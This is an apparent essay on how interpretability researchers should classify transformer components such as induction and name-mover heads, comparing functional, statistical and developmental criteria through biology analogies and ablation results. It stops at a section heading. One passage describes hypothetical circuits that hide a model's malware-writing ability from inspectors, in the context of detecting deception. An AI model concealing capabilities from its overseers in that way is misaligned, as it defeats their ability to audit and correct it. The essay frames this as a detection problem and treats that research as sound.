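# Should the parts of a neural network be sorted by function, statistics or developmental history?

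## The parts of a language model and three ways of sorting them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Researchers study a network's parts, or components, which can be any pieces they treat as units. They name the ones they find repeatedly, such as "induction heads", "previous-token heads" and "deception features". Each name stands for a type of part, but the field has no agreed rule for deciding which parts belong to the same type. Two parts might belong together because they do the same job, because they look alike when measured, or because they arose in the same way during training. Biologists face a similar choice with a bat's wing, which does the same job as a fly's wing but shares its ancestry with the human hand. Whether they group it with the fly's wing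 or the hand depends on the purpose of the classification.

### Inside a language model

Most language models are transformers, which predict text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each position in the text, the model outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. It computes these scores through a stack of layers, from one or two in toy models to 96 in GPT-3. Each position has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that list and adds its results to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes this as a sum in which a position, after any given layer, holds the initial encoding of its token plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the stream a communication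 channel because it does no processing of its own.

Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position, and another called a key for each position it could draw on. The better a position's key matches the query, the larger the share of the head's attention that position gets. The head then takes information from the positions it attends to and adds it to the current position's stream. Separate sets of weights determine where a head attends and what it copies from there.

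Layers also contain neurons, and each neuron computes a single number from the stream at one position. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, so researchers often work with features instead. In the most common usage, a feature is a direction in the network's activity that represents one property of the input or output, such as the text being in French. The activity at any one place is a list of numbers, and a direction is a fixed weighted combination of them. One popular way to find features is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to approximate the model's activity h as D times z, where D is a large dictionary of directions and z is a list of strengths that are nearly all zero.

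A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. To learn whether a part matters to a task, researchers ablate it, which means they remove or neutralise its output, and see what changes. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) performed more than 50,000 ablations of heads in small models. They warn that when two heads do similar work, ablating one can understate its importance.

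A run is one training of a model from one random starting point, or seed, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through. Pythia, a family of models released for research on training, has 154 checkpoints for each model size (*When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, 2026).

### An induction head at work

Suppose a model has read four tokens, "plum seven oak plum", and must predict the fifth. Knowledge of English doesn't help here, but "seven" followed the earlier "plum". An induction head at position 4 attends to "seven" at position 2 and raises the logit of "seven".

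A head in the first layer can't do this alone, because it has only the tokens themselves to work with. Its query at position 4 encodes "plum" and the key at position 2 encodes "seven", and nothing about those two words makes them match. The query could match position 1, which also holds "plum", but attending there would retrieve only "plum" again, not the word that came next. For the query to match position 2, that position needs a record of the token before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies this record by attending from every position to the one before and copying that token's identity forward.

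| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match with the query "plum" from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plum | nothing | no |
| 2 | seven | "preceded by plum" | yes |
| 3 | oak | "preceded by seven" | no |
| 4 | plum | "preceded by oak" | no |

The induction head, in a later layer, builds its keys from the third column. Its query now matches the key at position 2, and the head copies the token at that position. Elhage and colleagues describe the trick as building the keys from tokens shifted one place back. The shifting has to happen before the matching, so the mechanism needs two layers.

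Good evidence supports this account. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture of some models so that each key could blend in the key of the preceding position, which built in the function of a previous-token head. One-layer models ordinarily never show the sharp improvement in using earlier text that deeper models show early in training, but they did with this change. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained five ordinary one-layer models on a language full of repetition, and their induction scores never rose above 0.014 on a scale that runs to 1.

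Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism for the same job in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. In this mechanism, an earlier head working at position 4 finds the first "plum" and copies its position, 1. The induction head then adds one and attends to position 2.

### Three rules of membership

The name "induction head" came before any exact rule for using it. Olsson and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the earlier paper that introduced the term, concede that they were vague at first. They had found "a cluster of behaviors and mechanisms that tended to occur together" and named the heads that showed them. Researchers don't have to decide which of these properties makes a head an induction head until they find heads that have some of the properties but not others.

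A functional type groups parts that do the same job. An induction head, under this rule, is any head that, when the current token has occurred before, promotes the token that followed it last time. It doesn't matter how the head does this, so the GPT-2 version counts. Researchers can gather evidence that a head belongs to the type by ablating it or by measuring how much its output adds to the correct token's logit.

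The members of a statistical type have similar measurements, whether of activity, weights or connections. For induction heads the usual measurement starts from the attention matrix, a grid that records how much each position attends to each other position. Feed the model a string of n random tokens twice over. In the second half, an induction head at position i attends to position i − n + 1, so the grid shows a stripe parallel to its diagonal. (With "plum seven oak plum seven oak", n is 3, and the stripe links position 4 to 2, 5 to 3 and 6 to 4.) Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use the average attention along that stripe, normally with n = 50, as a "prefix-matching score":

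score = (1/n) × the sum of A(i, i − n + 1) for i from n + 1 to 2n

where A(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j. A head that always attended to the right place would score 1. Weights can serve as well. Elhage and colleagues reduced each head's weights to two numbers, one for how strongly it matches identical tokens and one for how strongly it copies what it attends to, and in a plot of the two the induction heads all sat in one extreme corner.

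The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, not what it then writes, so it is not a measure of function. Aoyama and colleagues measured the contribution to the logit separately, found that the two were closely related, and so reported mainly the attention score. That is reasonable for their models. But in a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues list one head that copies text literally, which scores 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying, and another that helps with translation, which scores 0.85 and 0.20. Their formal definition requires both the attention pattern and the effect on the output, so it already combines two rules. They still count the translation head as an induction head, though a stricter threshold for copying would have excluded it.

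A developmental type groups parts that arose in the same way during training. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the Pythia models, the previous-token head forms first. Howe found it well under way at 1.07 billion tokens, when the best induction score was still 0.019. At the next checkpoint Howe examined, that score had jumped to 0.93. A developmental rule would have to use this order rather than the token count, because Aoyama and colleagues showed that the timing shifts with the length of the training texts and the number of texts in each update. Model size made no significant difference to the timing.

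For a standard induction head, all of these rules give the same answer. A hypothetical head could start out as an induction head and later change function. It forms in the usual window, on top of a previous-token head, and copies repeated strings. As training continues, other heads take over the copying. The original head still attends exactly as before, so its stripe is just as bright, but its output has changed, and a later layer now uses that output to keep the layout of lists consistent. If the head were ablated at the last checkpoint, the model would repeat strings as well as before, but the layout of its lists would become inconsistent.

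Is it still an induction head? By function, no. By its attention pattern, yes, although a statistical rule based on its output weights would exclude it, so a statistical type has to say which measurements count. By history, yes, since later changes do not alter how the head arose. Two researchers could agree on every fact about this head and still report different numbers of induction heads in the model. (Even the functional "no" is an inference. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that after an ablation, later parts of a network can partly make up for the loss, so a part may do a job that its removal does not reveal.)

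Attention heads in real models can change function during training. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tracked individual heads, including "function vector" heads, which help a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Many of these began with induction scores as high as those of specialised induction heads, then gradually lost them as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. Because the heads' attention patterns changed along with their function, only the developmental rule would still group them with the induction heads.

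### Which unit to sort

So far the parts to be sorted have been attention heads, which are convenient because the architecture fixes how many there are and where each one begins and ends. Features are less clearly defined. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, list four things that researchers call a feature: a single neuron, a direction in the network's activity, an entry in the dictionary of an SAE, or a node in a circuit, meaning a unit that contributes causally to some behaviour.

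A neuron, a direction, an SAE dictionary entry and a circuit node need not be the same object. For example, a direction that separates French text from English may run across hundreds of neurons, none of which responds only to French. An SAE with a small dictionary might have one entry for French, while a larger one might have separate entries for French recipes and French news. Even if the language can be read from a direction, that direction may have no effect on what the model does next, in which case it is not a node in any circuit. Published definitions of a feature differ on this point. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant to the concept it stands for, whereas Joshi and colleagues count any subspace of the activity as a feature and leave its meaning to further evidence.

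A further ambiguity affects all of these. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) observes that "feature" sometimes means something inside the model and sometimes the property in the world that it represents. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. Two models may both have "a French feature" in the sense that both represent French, even if their vehicles have nothing else in common. Whether the two features are of the same type then depends on which sense is meant.

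Researchers need to decide what counts as one part before they can say whether two models share a type of part. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network. They would judge a division by how well it serves a particular purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. Hu and colleagues would treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against evidence from the levels above and below it. They cite the prefrontal cortex, where the activity of a population of neurons still carries information about a task after researchers exclude every neuron that is individually selective for it. Sorting only the selective neurons would therefore miss the task information carried by the rest of the population.

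The two views are compatible, since a purpose can narrow the candidates and evidence can then eliminate some of them. An induction head cannot work without an earlier head, so the pair could just as well be treated as the unit. Hu and colleagues report studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant through training and across models of different sizes, while the parts that carried it out changed. A type of circuit may therefore remain stable when a type of head does not.

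### What the types are for

The main reason to sort parts is to apply what we learn about one model to another. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most of the ability of small attention-only models to use earlier text. They had no ablations for their full-scale models. Extending the finding to those models rests partly on the premise that the heads in both are of the same type, and they grade that part of their case as analogy. How far such findings can be extended depends on what recurs from model to model. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of "universality", in which independently trained models arrive at similar algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge, and they find the weak form better supported. That favours defining types by what parts compute over defining them by the fine detail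 of how a model represents things.

Sorting parts into types also makes it possible to describe a large network briefly. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) surveys all 1,024 attention heads in Mistral-7B, a mid-sized open model, and sorts their attention into twelve operations. It leaves aside "sinks", which receive surplus attention. Attention to the previous token accounts for 8.1 percent, while induction, copying and a group of structural operations together account for about a tenth. The 17.3 percent that goes to distant function tokens, such as grammatical words, fits none of the twelve operations. This gap is tolerable in a summary, because the reader still learns where most of the attention goes.

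The most demanding use of a classification is to claim that a model contains no part or circuit of a given type. Williams and colleagues describe a major hope that the field can detect unsafe processing, especially deception, that does not show in a model's outward behaviour. A developer who wanted to reassure a regulator this way would have to say what type of circuit they had searched for, and a loose functional label would not be enough. Williams and colleagues imagine one circuit that hides a model's malware-writing ability from inspectors, another that withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third that holds back a diagnosis and sends a user with chest pain to emergency care. All three conceal information, and standard methods might flag them all as deceptive.

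A rule that is too narrow misses some members of a category. When a researcher claims that a model lacks a function, this is a worse error than including things that don't belong, because a single missed member makes the claim false. For example, a search that recognised induction circuits only by their previous-token head would miss the address-copying kind in GPT-2, and could lead a researcher to conclude that a model lacks a function it performs.

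## Sorting parts by what they do

A functional type groups parts that do the same job, but philosophers of biology define a part's job in two ways. Its causal-role function is what it contributes to the system now, and its selected-effect function is the effect that past selection kept it for. The two are the same for a healthy heart, which pumps blood and exists because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive. They differ for a heart that cannot pump and for a part that has taken on new work.

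### Two meanings of function

Robert Cummins introduced causal-role function in 1975. A scientist chooses a capacity of a whole system and explains it by what the parts can do. On Cummins's definition, something a part can do is its function if a good explanation of that capacity relies on it. *Function Without Purpose* (Amundson and Lauder, 1994) applies this definition to an animal's jaw. An anatomist explains how the jaw crushes food by pointing out that a certain muscle contracts and pulls two bones together. The muscle has this function regardless of what the animal eats or how its jaw evolved.

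Critics objected that the definition counts too many things as functions, including clouds making rain and the heart adding to an animal's weight. Cummins accepted that such analyses are possible but thought them trivial. An analysis is valuable when the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity it explains and different in kind from it, and when the parts are organised in a complex way. A transformer easily meets this standard. Each head only attends and copies, but many heads together can identify which of two people received a drink.

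The selected-effect account defines a part's function by its history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is F when X is there because it does F, and F is a consequence of X's being there. Karen Neander's 1991 version applies this to natural selection, so that a part's function is to do whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors and so caused selection to favour the genes that produce it. A heart's thumping noise did not help anyone's ancestors, so making that noise is not one of the heart's functions.

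Ruth Millikan and Neander both argued that causal-role accounts cannot explain malfunction. A badly malformed heart cannot pump blood, so a causal-role account cannot say that pumping is its function. But it is still a heart, and doctors call it defective because it fails to do what hearts are for. Millikan and Neander argued that only a history of selection can set a standard that an individual part fails to meet. Neander added that most biological categories can be defined only by function.

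Amundson and Lauder call that last claim "utterly false". Anatomists identify most body parts by their structure, their connections to neighbouring parts and their origin in the embryo. For example, "patella" is the anatomical name for the bone whose functional name is "kneecap". A patella need not cover a knee, and in some species it is much reduced. Similarly, an anatomist could recognise a mammal's heart that had never pumped by examining a sample of it, because specialised discs join its muscle cells and no other tissue has that structure. Griffiths, another philosopher of biology, makes the same point about wrist bones, which count as carpals because they derive from a particular element in an ancestral limb (a case of homology).

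This answers the malfunction argument for vertebrate hearts, but not for "heart" as a category that covers both vertebrates and molluscs, whose hearts evolved separately and share only their function. Amundson and Lauder accept that categories such as eye, wing and gut are functional in this way. They do not think that causal roles define organs. In their account, comparative anatomists first classify the parts, and functional anatomists then measure what those parts do.

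They also doubt that biologists can often establish a selected effect. Experiments with model insects suggest that very short wings did not help an insect fly but did help it warm up. Selection may therefore have favoured wings first for temperature control and only later for flight, and nobody can tell when the change came. Another difficulty is that selection on one trait alters others. Selecting lizards for endurance might also give them larger hearts and change the number of eggs they lay, though selection favoured neither effect.

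### What training could keep a part for

The malfunction problem arises in networks too. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, re-examined a head in Pythia-160M that an earlier study had labelled a previous-token head. Over 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. One could say that the head does its job badly, or that it has some other job that includes attending to the previous token. A causal-role account can describe what the head contributes in each case, but it provides no standard for counting the other 58 percent as errors.

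Philosophers who study mental representation want such a standard because a representation must be able to be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of neurons in the visual cortex that evolved to detect edges. When such a neuron fires and no edge is present, it misrepresents the scene, because selection favoured it for detecting edges. They hold that learning, like evolution, can confer such functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports that most defenders of these theories allow natural selection "or some other similar process".

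Gradient descent, the standard method of training, is a candidate for such a process. After each batch of text, it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection in which the finished weights encode the functions the model was selected to perform. Grindrod (2024) uses Millikan's own theory to ask whether language models use words meaningfully.

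The comparison with natural selection is loose. Natural selection favours some members of a population over others, whereas an ordinary training run adjusts a single network that doesn't compete or reproduce. Engineers also decide which heads the network has, so training explains only the heads' weights. Wright's formula can be adapted so that a head would have the selected function F if it has its current weights because doing F reduced the training error. Many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a large weight is "kept for" what it does in a fairly literal sense, because it stays large only if the updates that reduce error keep restoring it.

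Even so, a researcher would find it hard to say what a given head was kept for. Each training update combines the errors from thousands of predictions, so a head's weights reflect many demands at once, much as a lizard's body does. But interpretability researchers can load successive checkpoints from the period when the head's weights were changing, ablate the head in each, and see which predictions get worse. Biologists can't run the equivalent experiment on extinct animals, such as removing the wings from an early insect's ancestors and counting their descendants.

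Selected functions can also change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which was first sold as wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, and its makers then added colours and moulds. The new use would not have made it a toy without the redesign. By this standard, a head acquires a new function when further training adjusts it for new work, but not when another part merely starts to read its output. According to *Machine learning, functions and goals*, reinforcement learning, unlike supervised learning, is sensitive to how a system's outputs affect what happens next. Training could therefore keep a part for predicting text at one stage and for bringing about results over a whole conversation at another.

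When interpretability researchers describe what an attention head does, they nearly always mean its causal role. They choose a task and look for the parts that contribute to it, which requires no record of training, but the resulting labels are relative to the task they chose.

### From an attention pattern to a causal claim

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, sets out the usual procedure with unusual care. It starts with a score for an attention pattern. For each head, Xu measures how much attention goes from the position where the task is decided to the positions that matter for it, and compares this with an even spread:

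selectivity = attention to the target positions ÷ (1 / (T − k))

where T is the number of tokens in the text and k is the number of target positions. In Xu's test for induction heads each text has 256 tokens and the target is one position, so an even spread would give it about 0.4 percent of the attention. A head that gives it 20 percent scores 0.2 × 255, or 51.

Xu then applies thresholds, counting a head as part of the induction circuit if it scores at least 50 and as part of the previous-token circuit if it scores at least 100. The threshold of 50 came from ablations of one model, Pythia 410M, where removing every head above that score reduced performance on the induction test to zero. In the larger Pythia 1B, three heads score above 50. Removing them produces 94 percent of the full effect, but producing all of it requires lowering the threshold to 30 and removing six heads. The number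 of induction heads in that model therefore depends on how much of the effect a researcher wants to account for.

Xu then ablates the selected heads together and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. The last step is a control, in which Xu ablates the same number of other heads, chosen at random from the same layers. If accuracy falls as much, the attention pattern was irrelevant. Removing all the heads in those layers gives an upper limit on the drop for comparison.

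Early studies of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, had no such common procedure. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) found that these studies used different scores and cut-offs for the same labels. One classed a head as "local" if an adjacent token received the most attention at least 90 percent of the time. Another trained an image classifier to recognise the pattern in images of the attention grid. For "syntactic" heads, one study required a head to beat a simple baseline by 10 percent, while another required a substantial improvement without specifying a figure. Pande and colleagues replaced these criteria with a single ratio, the average attention to the target tokens divided by the average attention to all tokens. They assigned a role only if a statistical test over 1,000 texts showed that the ratio exceeded 3, because a few extreme sentences could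 otherwise lift a head's average above the threshold. They call the results "functional roles", but the ratio, like the prefix-matching score for induction heads, measures only where a head attends.

A score can be in doubt even when its formula is stated. Xu's formula cannot give a score higher than the number of tokens in the text, yet Xu reports that some heads score a million or more for attention to the previous token. The stated formula cannot have produced those scores, so another researcher could not be sure of applying the threshold of 100 in the same way.

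### The same task in three models

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tests whether types of head that researchers identified in one model do the same work in others. Its main test case is indirect-object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject.

Wang and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 small does this, and their classes of head became standard. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before, and previous-token and induction heads help detect this. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use the result to steer the model away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Negative name movers work against the copying, and backup name movers take over some of the copying if a researcher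 ablates the name movers.

Xu looked for four of these attention patterns in three models of about a billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different collections of text. OLMoE 1B-7B was trained on the same kind of text as OLMo, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only 8 of 64 alternative sub-networks in a layer. All three assign the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on nearly every prompt. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Xu replaced the output of each group of heads with its average. Accuracy is the share of 500 prompts on which the correct name was the model's top prediction.

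| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 90.4 | 87.8 | 58.6 |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Pythia can hardly do the task without its previous-token heads, while the other two models do better without theirs. Pythia also improves slightly when it loses the heads that look like name movers. In OLMoE, removing the name movers costs 18 points, whereas removing random heads from the same layers costs half a point on average over ten draws. (Xu also reports that "GPT-2 124M" fails the task, which seems to contradict the original study. But the model in question is a retrained copy of the architecture with different training text, and not the one that Wang and colleagues analysed.)

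All three models have heads that attend to the previous token (the capacity F, in Cummins's terms), but a good explanation of indirect-object identification (the capacity G) relies on them only in Pythia. "Previous-token head" therefore names a type found in all three models if the type is defined by its attention pattern, but only in Pythia if it is defined by its contribution to this task.

Xu extended the comparison to three more tasks. In the greater-than task, a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and must choose a number above 32. In the successor task, it must give the next item in a sequence of days, months or numbers. In variable binding, it is given the cities where two people live and must output the city for one of them. For each task, Xu defined another attention pattern that heads devoted to the task might show.

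| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | name-mover heads, −18 |
| Greater-than | greater-than heads, −69 | no group lowers accuracy | previous-token heads, −6 |
| Successor | successor heads, −38 | successor heads, −81 | previous-token heads, −58 |
| Variable binding | binding heads, +37 | previous-token heads, −32 | previous-token heads, −38 |

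Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations have the same main cause at a similar strength. The variable-binding row weakens this conclusion, because OLMo and OLMoE both depend mainly on previous-token heads there and each loses about two fifths of its starting accuracy (79 and 91 percent, respectively). The broader finding still holds because the rest of the grid varies a great deal. Heads with the same label can also behave differently. Previously described successor heads attend mainly to the current token, and OLMo's top candidate gives that token 98 percent of its attention, but Pythia's top candidate gives 91 percent to the previous token.

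Xu lists ten random control draws each for the name-mover, S-inhibition, greater-than and successor heads, but none for the previous-token heads or for variable binding. The largest effect on the indirect-object task, Pythia's 82 points, therefore lacks the control that supports the smaller ones. OLMo's five successor heads are all in the first layer, where removing five random heads lowers the score by 58 points on average. Removing the successor heads lowers it by 81, only 1.4 times as much. Each model also comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between models might also appear between two runs of the same model.

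The choice of measure can also change which heads appear to matter. Removing OLMo's greater-than heads barely changes its accuracy on the greater-than task, but the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers shrinks from about 5 to about 3. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads has no effect on accuracy in the indirect-object task, but the right name's lead over the wrong one falls from 3.95 to 0.95. On greater-than, OLMoE's previous-token heads have the largest effect on accuracy (6.0 points, against 4.6 for the greater-than heads), but the greater-than heads have slightly more effect on the gap in scores.

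Xu sorts the outcomes of such tests into five categories. A group of heads is a primary cause if ablating it does more damage than ablating any other group, and at least three times as much as ablating random heads. It is a secondary cause if it meets the same threshold against random heads, usually with a loss of ten points or more, but ablating another group does more damage. A correlate shows the expected attention pattern but has little effect on the task. An interferer is a group whose removal improves the model's performance on the task. A result is null if ablating random heads has roughly the same effect.

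These categories are useful because researchers used to report only whether they had found a circuit. Xu does not yet apply them strictly. Xu classes OLMo's name movers as a secondary cause, though removing them does only 1.8 times as much damage as removing random heads. Xu also classes OLMoE's previous-token heads as a null result on the indirect-object task, though removing them raises accuracy by 26 points. Xu identifies only one group as a clear interferer.

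### What an ablation can miss

Xu's example of a correlate is Pythia's name movers, which attend to the right name even though the model doesn't need them, apparently because earlier layers have already worked out the answer. But the name movers do affect accuracy when the S-inhibition heads are missing. Ablating the S-inhibition heads alone lowers accuracy from 90 to about 57 percent, and ablating the name movers as well lowers it to 38 percent, with the model slightly preferring the wrong name. So when ablating one part has no effect, this shows only that the model doesn't need that part while the rest of the model is intact.

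Self-repair, in which later parts of the network make up for some of the loss, also distorts the result of an ablation. Hu and colleagues note that the extent of self-repair varies between inputs, and they compare self-repair with research on songbirds. A zebra finch's song breaks down at once when researchers suddenly silence a certain region of its brain, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden failure comes partly from disturbing other regions that were receiving signals from the silenced one, so an ablation can overstate a part's contribution as well as understate it.

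Backup name movers are a category only because of self-repair, and they may not have a function in an intact model. Cummins would assign them one only if the explanation of the model's normal performance relied on them. The anatomists Walter Bock and Gerd von Wahlert, whose work Amundson and Lauder discuss, instead counted every capacity of a structure as a function, including those the animal never uses. They would test a muscle at 40 percent of its resting length even if it never shortened by more than 10 percent in life. Tests on random strings of tokens similarly show what a head can do, which may be more than it does in ordinary text.

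What a part appears to do also depends on how a researcher removes it. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 small that seemed to detect whether a token had already appeared. When he set their output to zero, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 14 percent on sentences with a repeated word and hardly changed on sentences without one, as expected if the heads specialise in repetition. When he instead replaced their output with its average, perplexity rose by 9 percent on sentences with repeats and by 13 percent on those without. The two methods differed more for four induction heads. On sentences with repeats, setting their output to zero raised perplexity by 152 percent, while replacing it with its average raised perplexity by 1.5 percent, too little to distinguish from no effect.

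Balogh, like Xu in the comparison of three models, prefers replacing a head's output with its average to setting it to zero. A zero can be an abnormal input for later layers, so part of the damage may come from that abnormality rather than from losing the head's contribution. But averaging preserves whatever the head contributes equally on every input. Both methods measure a head's effect relative to a substitute, so researchers ought to state which substitute they used when they label a head by function.

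### Heads with several jobs, and labels that change

Many heads have more than one role. Pande and colleagues tested each role separately and found that, on average over four language tasks, 71 percent of the syntactic heads in BERT were also local. This is partly because grammatically related words tend to be close together. On one task, a single middle-layer head had eight of the nine detailed roles they tested for.

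In Xu's data, head 8 in layer 12 of OLMo fits several functional types. Most of its attention goes to the first token of the text, which would make it an attention sink. It also belongs to the induction circuit and ranks second among the candidate name movers and first among the candidate greater-than heads. When Xu removes it alone, the model's score on variable binding drops by 10 points. On the causal-role account, a part can have a different function for each capacity it helps to explain. Functional types therefore overlap, so a list of them does not sort a model's heads into separate groups the way a list of species sorts animals.

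Sorting each head by its strongest pattern doesn't solve the problem. Five heads in Pythia matched the pattern for variable binding, yet ablating them raised the model's accuracy from 49 to 86 percent. Four of the five were mainly attention sinks. When Xu excluded all such heads and selected five others, ablating the new group lowered accuracy by 16 points, which suggested that the filter had found the heads that support the task. In OLMo, the same filter excluded all five original candidates because they were mainly attention sinks, but three of them supported the task, one interfered with it and one made no difference. Xu therefore recommends ablating heads one at a time as well as in groups.

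Closer study often changes a label. Wang and colleagues named some attention heads negative name movers because, in the indirect-object task, they lower the score of the name that other heads are copying. McDougall and colleagues later studied one of these heads exhaustively and described its function as copy suppression. When earlier layers already favour a word that appears in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. It does this for words of all kinds, so the old label was too narrow, though it was accurate for the prompts on which the head was first studied.

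A label can also be wrong. Balogh at first thought his four heads worked like a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses an item that is in the set, but it sometimes reports one that isn't, and it makes this error more often as it fills up. One of the heads, in layer 3, matched the predicted error curve almost perfectly. But in that experiment the texts with more distinct words were also longer. When Balogh fixed the length at 200 tokens, the head responded to every new word as if it were a repeat, even when the text held only five distinct tokens. The ordinary heads he used for comparison did the same. He reclassified the layer 3 head as one that attends broadly to all the earlier text.

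The other three heads passed the control. They were already known, since they rank first, second and fourth among the duplicate-token heads of GPT-2 small, but they respond to many kinds of repeated words, not only names. As with copy suppression, the first label came from a single task, and a wider range of inputs led to a more general one. We should expect functional labels to change like this, because they depend on which capacity the researcher set out to explain. That also makes them a poor basis for counting parts. In the published analyses that Haklay and colleagues collected, the indirect-object circuit has 18 heads in six groups in GPT-2 small and 14 heads in seven groups in Pythia-160M. Some of that difference may come from the models and some from how finely each team chose to divide the circuit's work.

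### More than one circuit for a behaviour

Better experiments might help with the problems above, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises a harder one, which is whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. In statistics, this means that the data and assumptions together allow only one answer. The paper reports four ways in which mechanistic explanations are not identifiable. Several circuits can reproduce a model's behaviour without error, and a single circuit can have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms can match the network's internal computation perfectly under causal tests, and one algorithm can match equally well in several places in the network.

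Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs A and B is 1. It might compute "A or B" and subtract "A and B", or it might compute "A without B" and "B without A" and add them. The outputs are identical, so a researcher has to look inside to see which method the network uses. If the network contains units that fit both descriptions, looking inside won't show which is right either, and a unit might be an "or" detector in one explanation and have no role in the other.

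These results show what can happen, but not how often it happens in large language models. They still matter for any functional type because, on Cummins's definition, a part has its function relative to an explanation of the system. If two explanations are equally good, the part has two functions or none, and more ablations of the same kind will not decide between them. A researcher could prefer the simpler explanation, or the one that also holds on new inputs, but that requires a rule that does not come from ablation.

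A task is sometimes the wrong unit for sorting parts by function, because a model may not handle every example of it in the same way. Researchers usually assume that it does, and look for one circuit per task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this assumption by finding circuits for different variants of the same task. The circuits shared only some of their connections, and a circuit from one variant could reproduce the model's behaviour on another poorly. The paper proposes grouping examples by how similarly the model processes them, before making any judgement about function, and then finding a circuit for each group. It treats the groups as hypotheses, to be tested by checking whether their circuits behave differently.

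### Why function is still worth sorting by

The best reason to keep functional types is that most people who use a classification want to know what parts do. An engineer who wants to stop a model from revealing home addresses needs to find the parts whose removal would stop it. Knowing that a head has the attention pattern of a name mover doesn't help if the model works just as well without that head. Xu's results support this argument, even though they make functional types look untidy. Attention patterns alone would have led a researcher to Pythia's name movers, but the ablations pointed to its previous-token heads.

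Functional types can also group parts that have nothing else in common. Biologists need a word that covers both squid and human eyes, which evolved separately, and an auditor needs a category for circuits that conceal information, however they do it. Philosophers who classify organs by descent do not dispute this. Griffiths says that he and Amundson and Lauder give classification by causal function a larger role than Neander does. Causal roles also have a practical advantage over selected effects, because an experimenter can demonstrate them in the present system.

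This defence requires the label to be specific. Another researcher could test the claim that "previous-token heads are the main cause of indirect-object identification in Pythia 1B, by accuracy, when their output is replaced by its average", and might find it false. The label "Pythia's indirect-object heads" omits most of the details that make this claim testable. Haklay and colleagues suggest also checking whether parts with the same description are functionally interchangeable, as two heads that do the same job should be.

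But a specific label holds for only one model and one task, and the comparison of three models gives little reason to expect the same heads to matter in a fourth. Researchers also need to have the task in mind already, because an ablation shows effects only on the behaviours they measure. Functional anatomists are in a better position, because by the time they measure what a muscle does, comparative anatomists have already identified it by other means and can find the same muscle in another animal before anyone knows what it does there.

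## Sorting parts by measured likeness

Researchers can find statistical types without choosing a task or knowing what any part does. They measure every head or neuron in the same way, calculate how similar the parts are and use an algorithm to group them. Biologists tried to classify whole organisms this way in the 1950s and 1960s, and the objections they faced apply equally to attention heads.

### Numerical taxonomy

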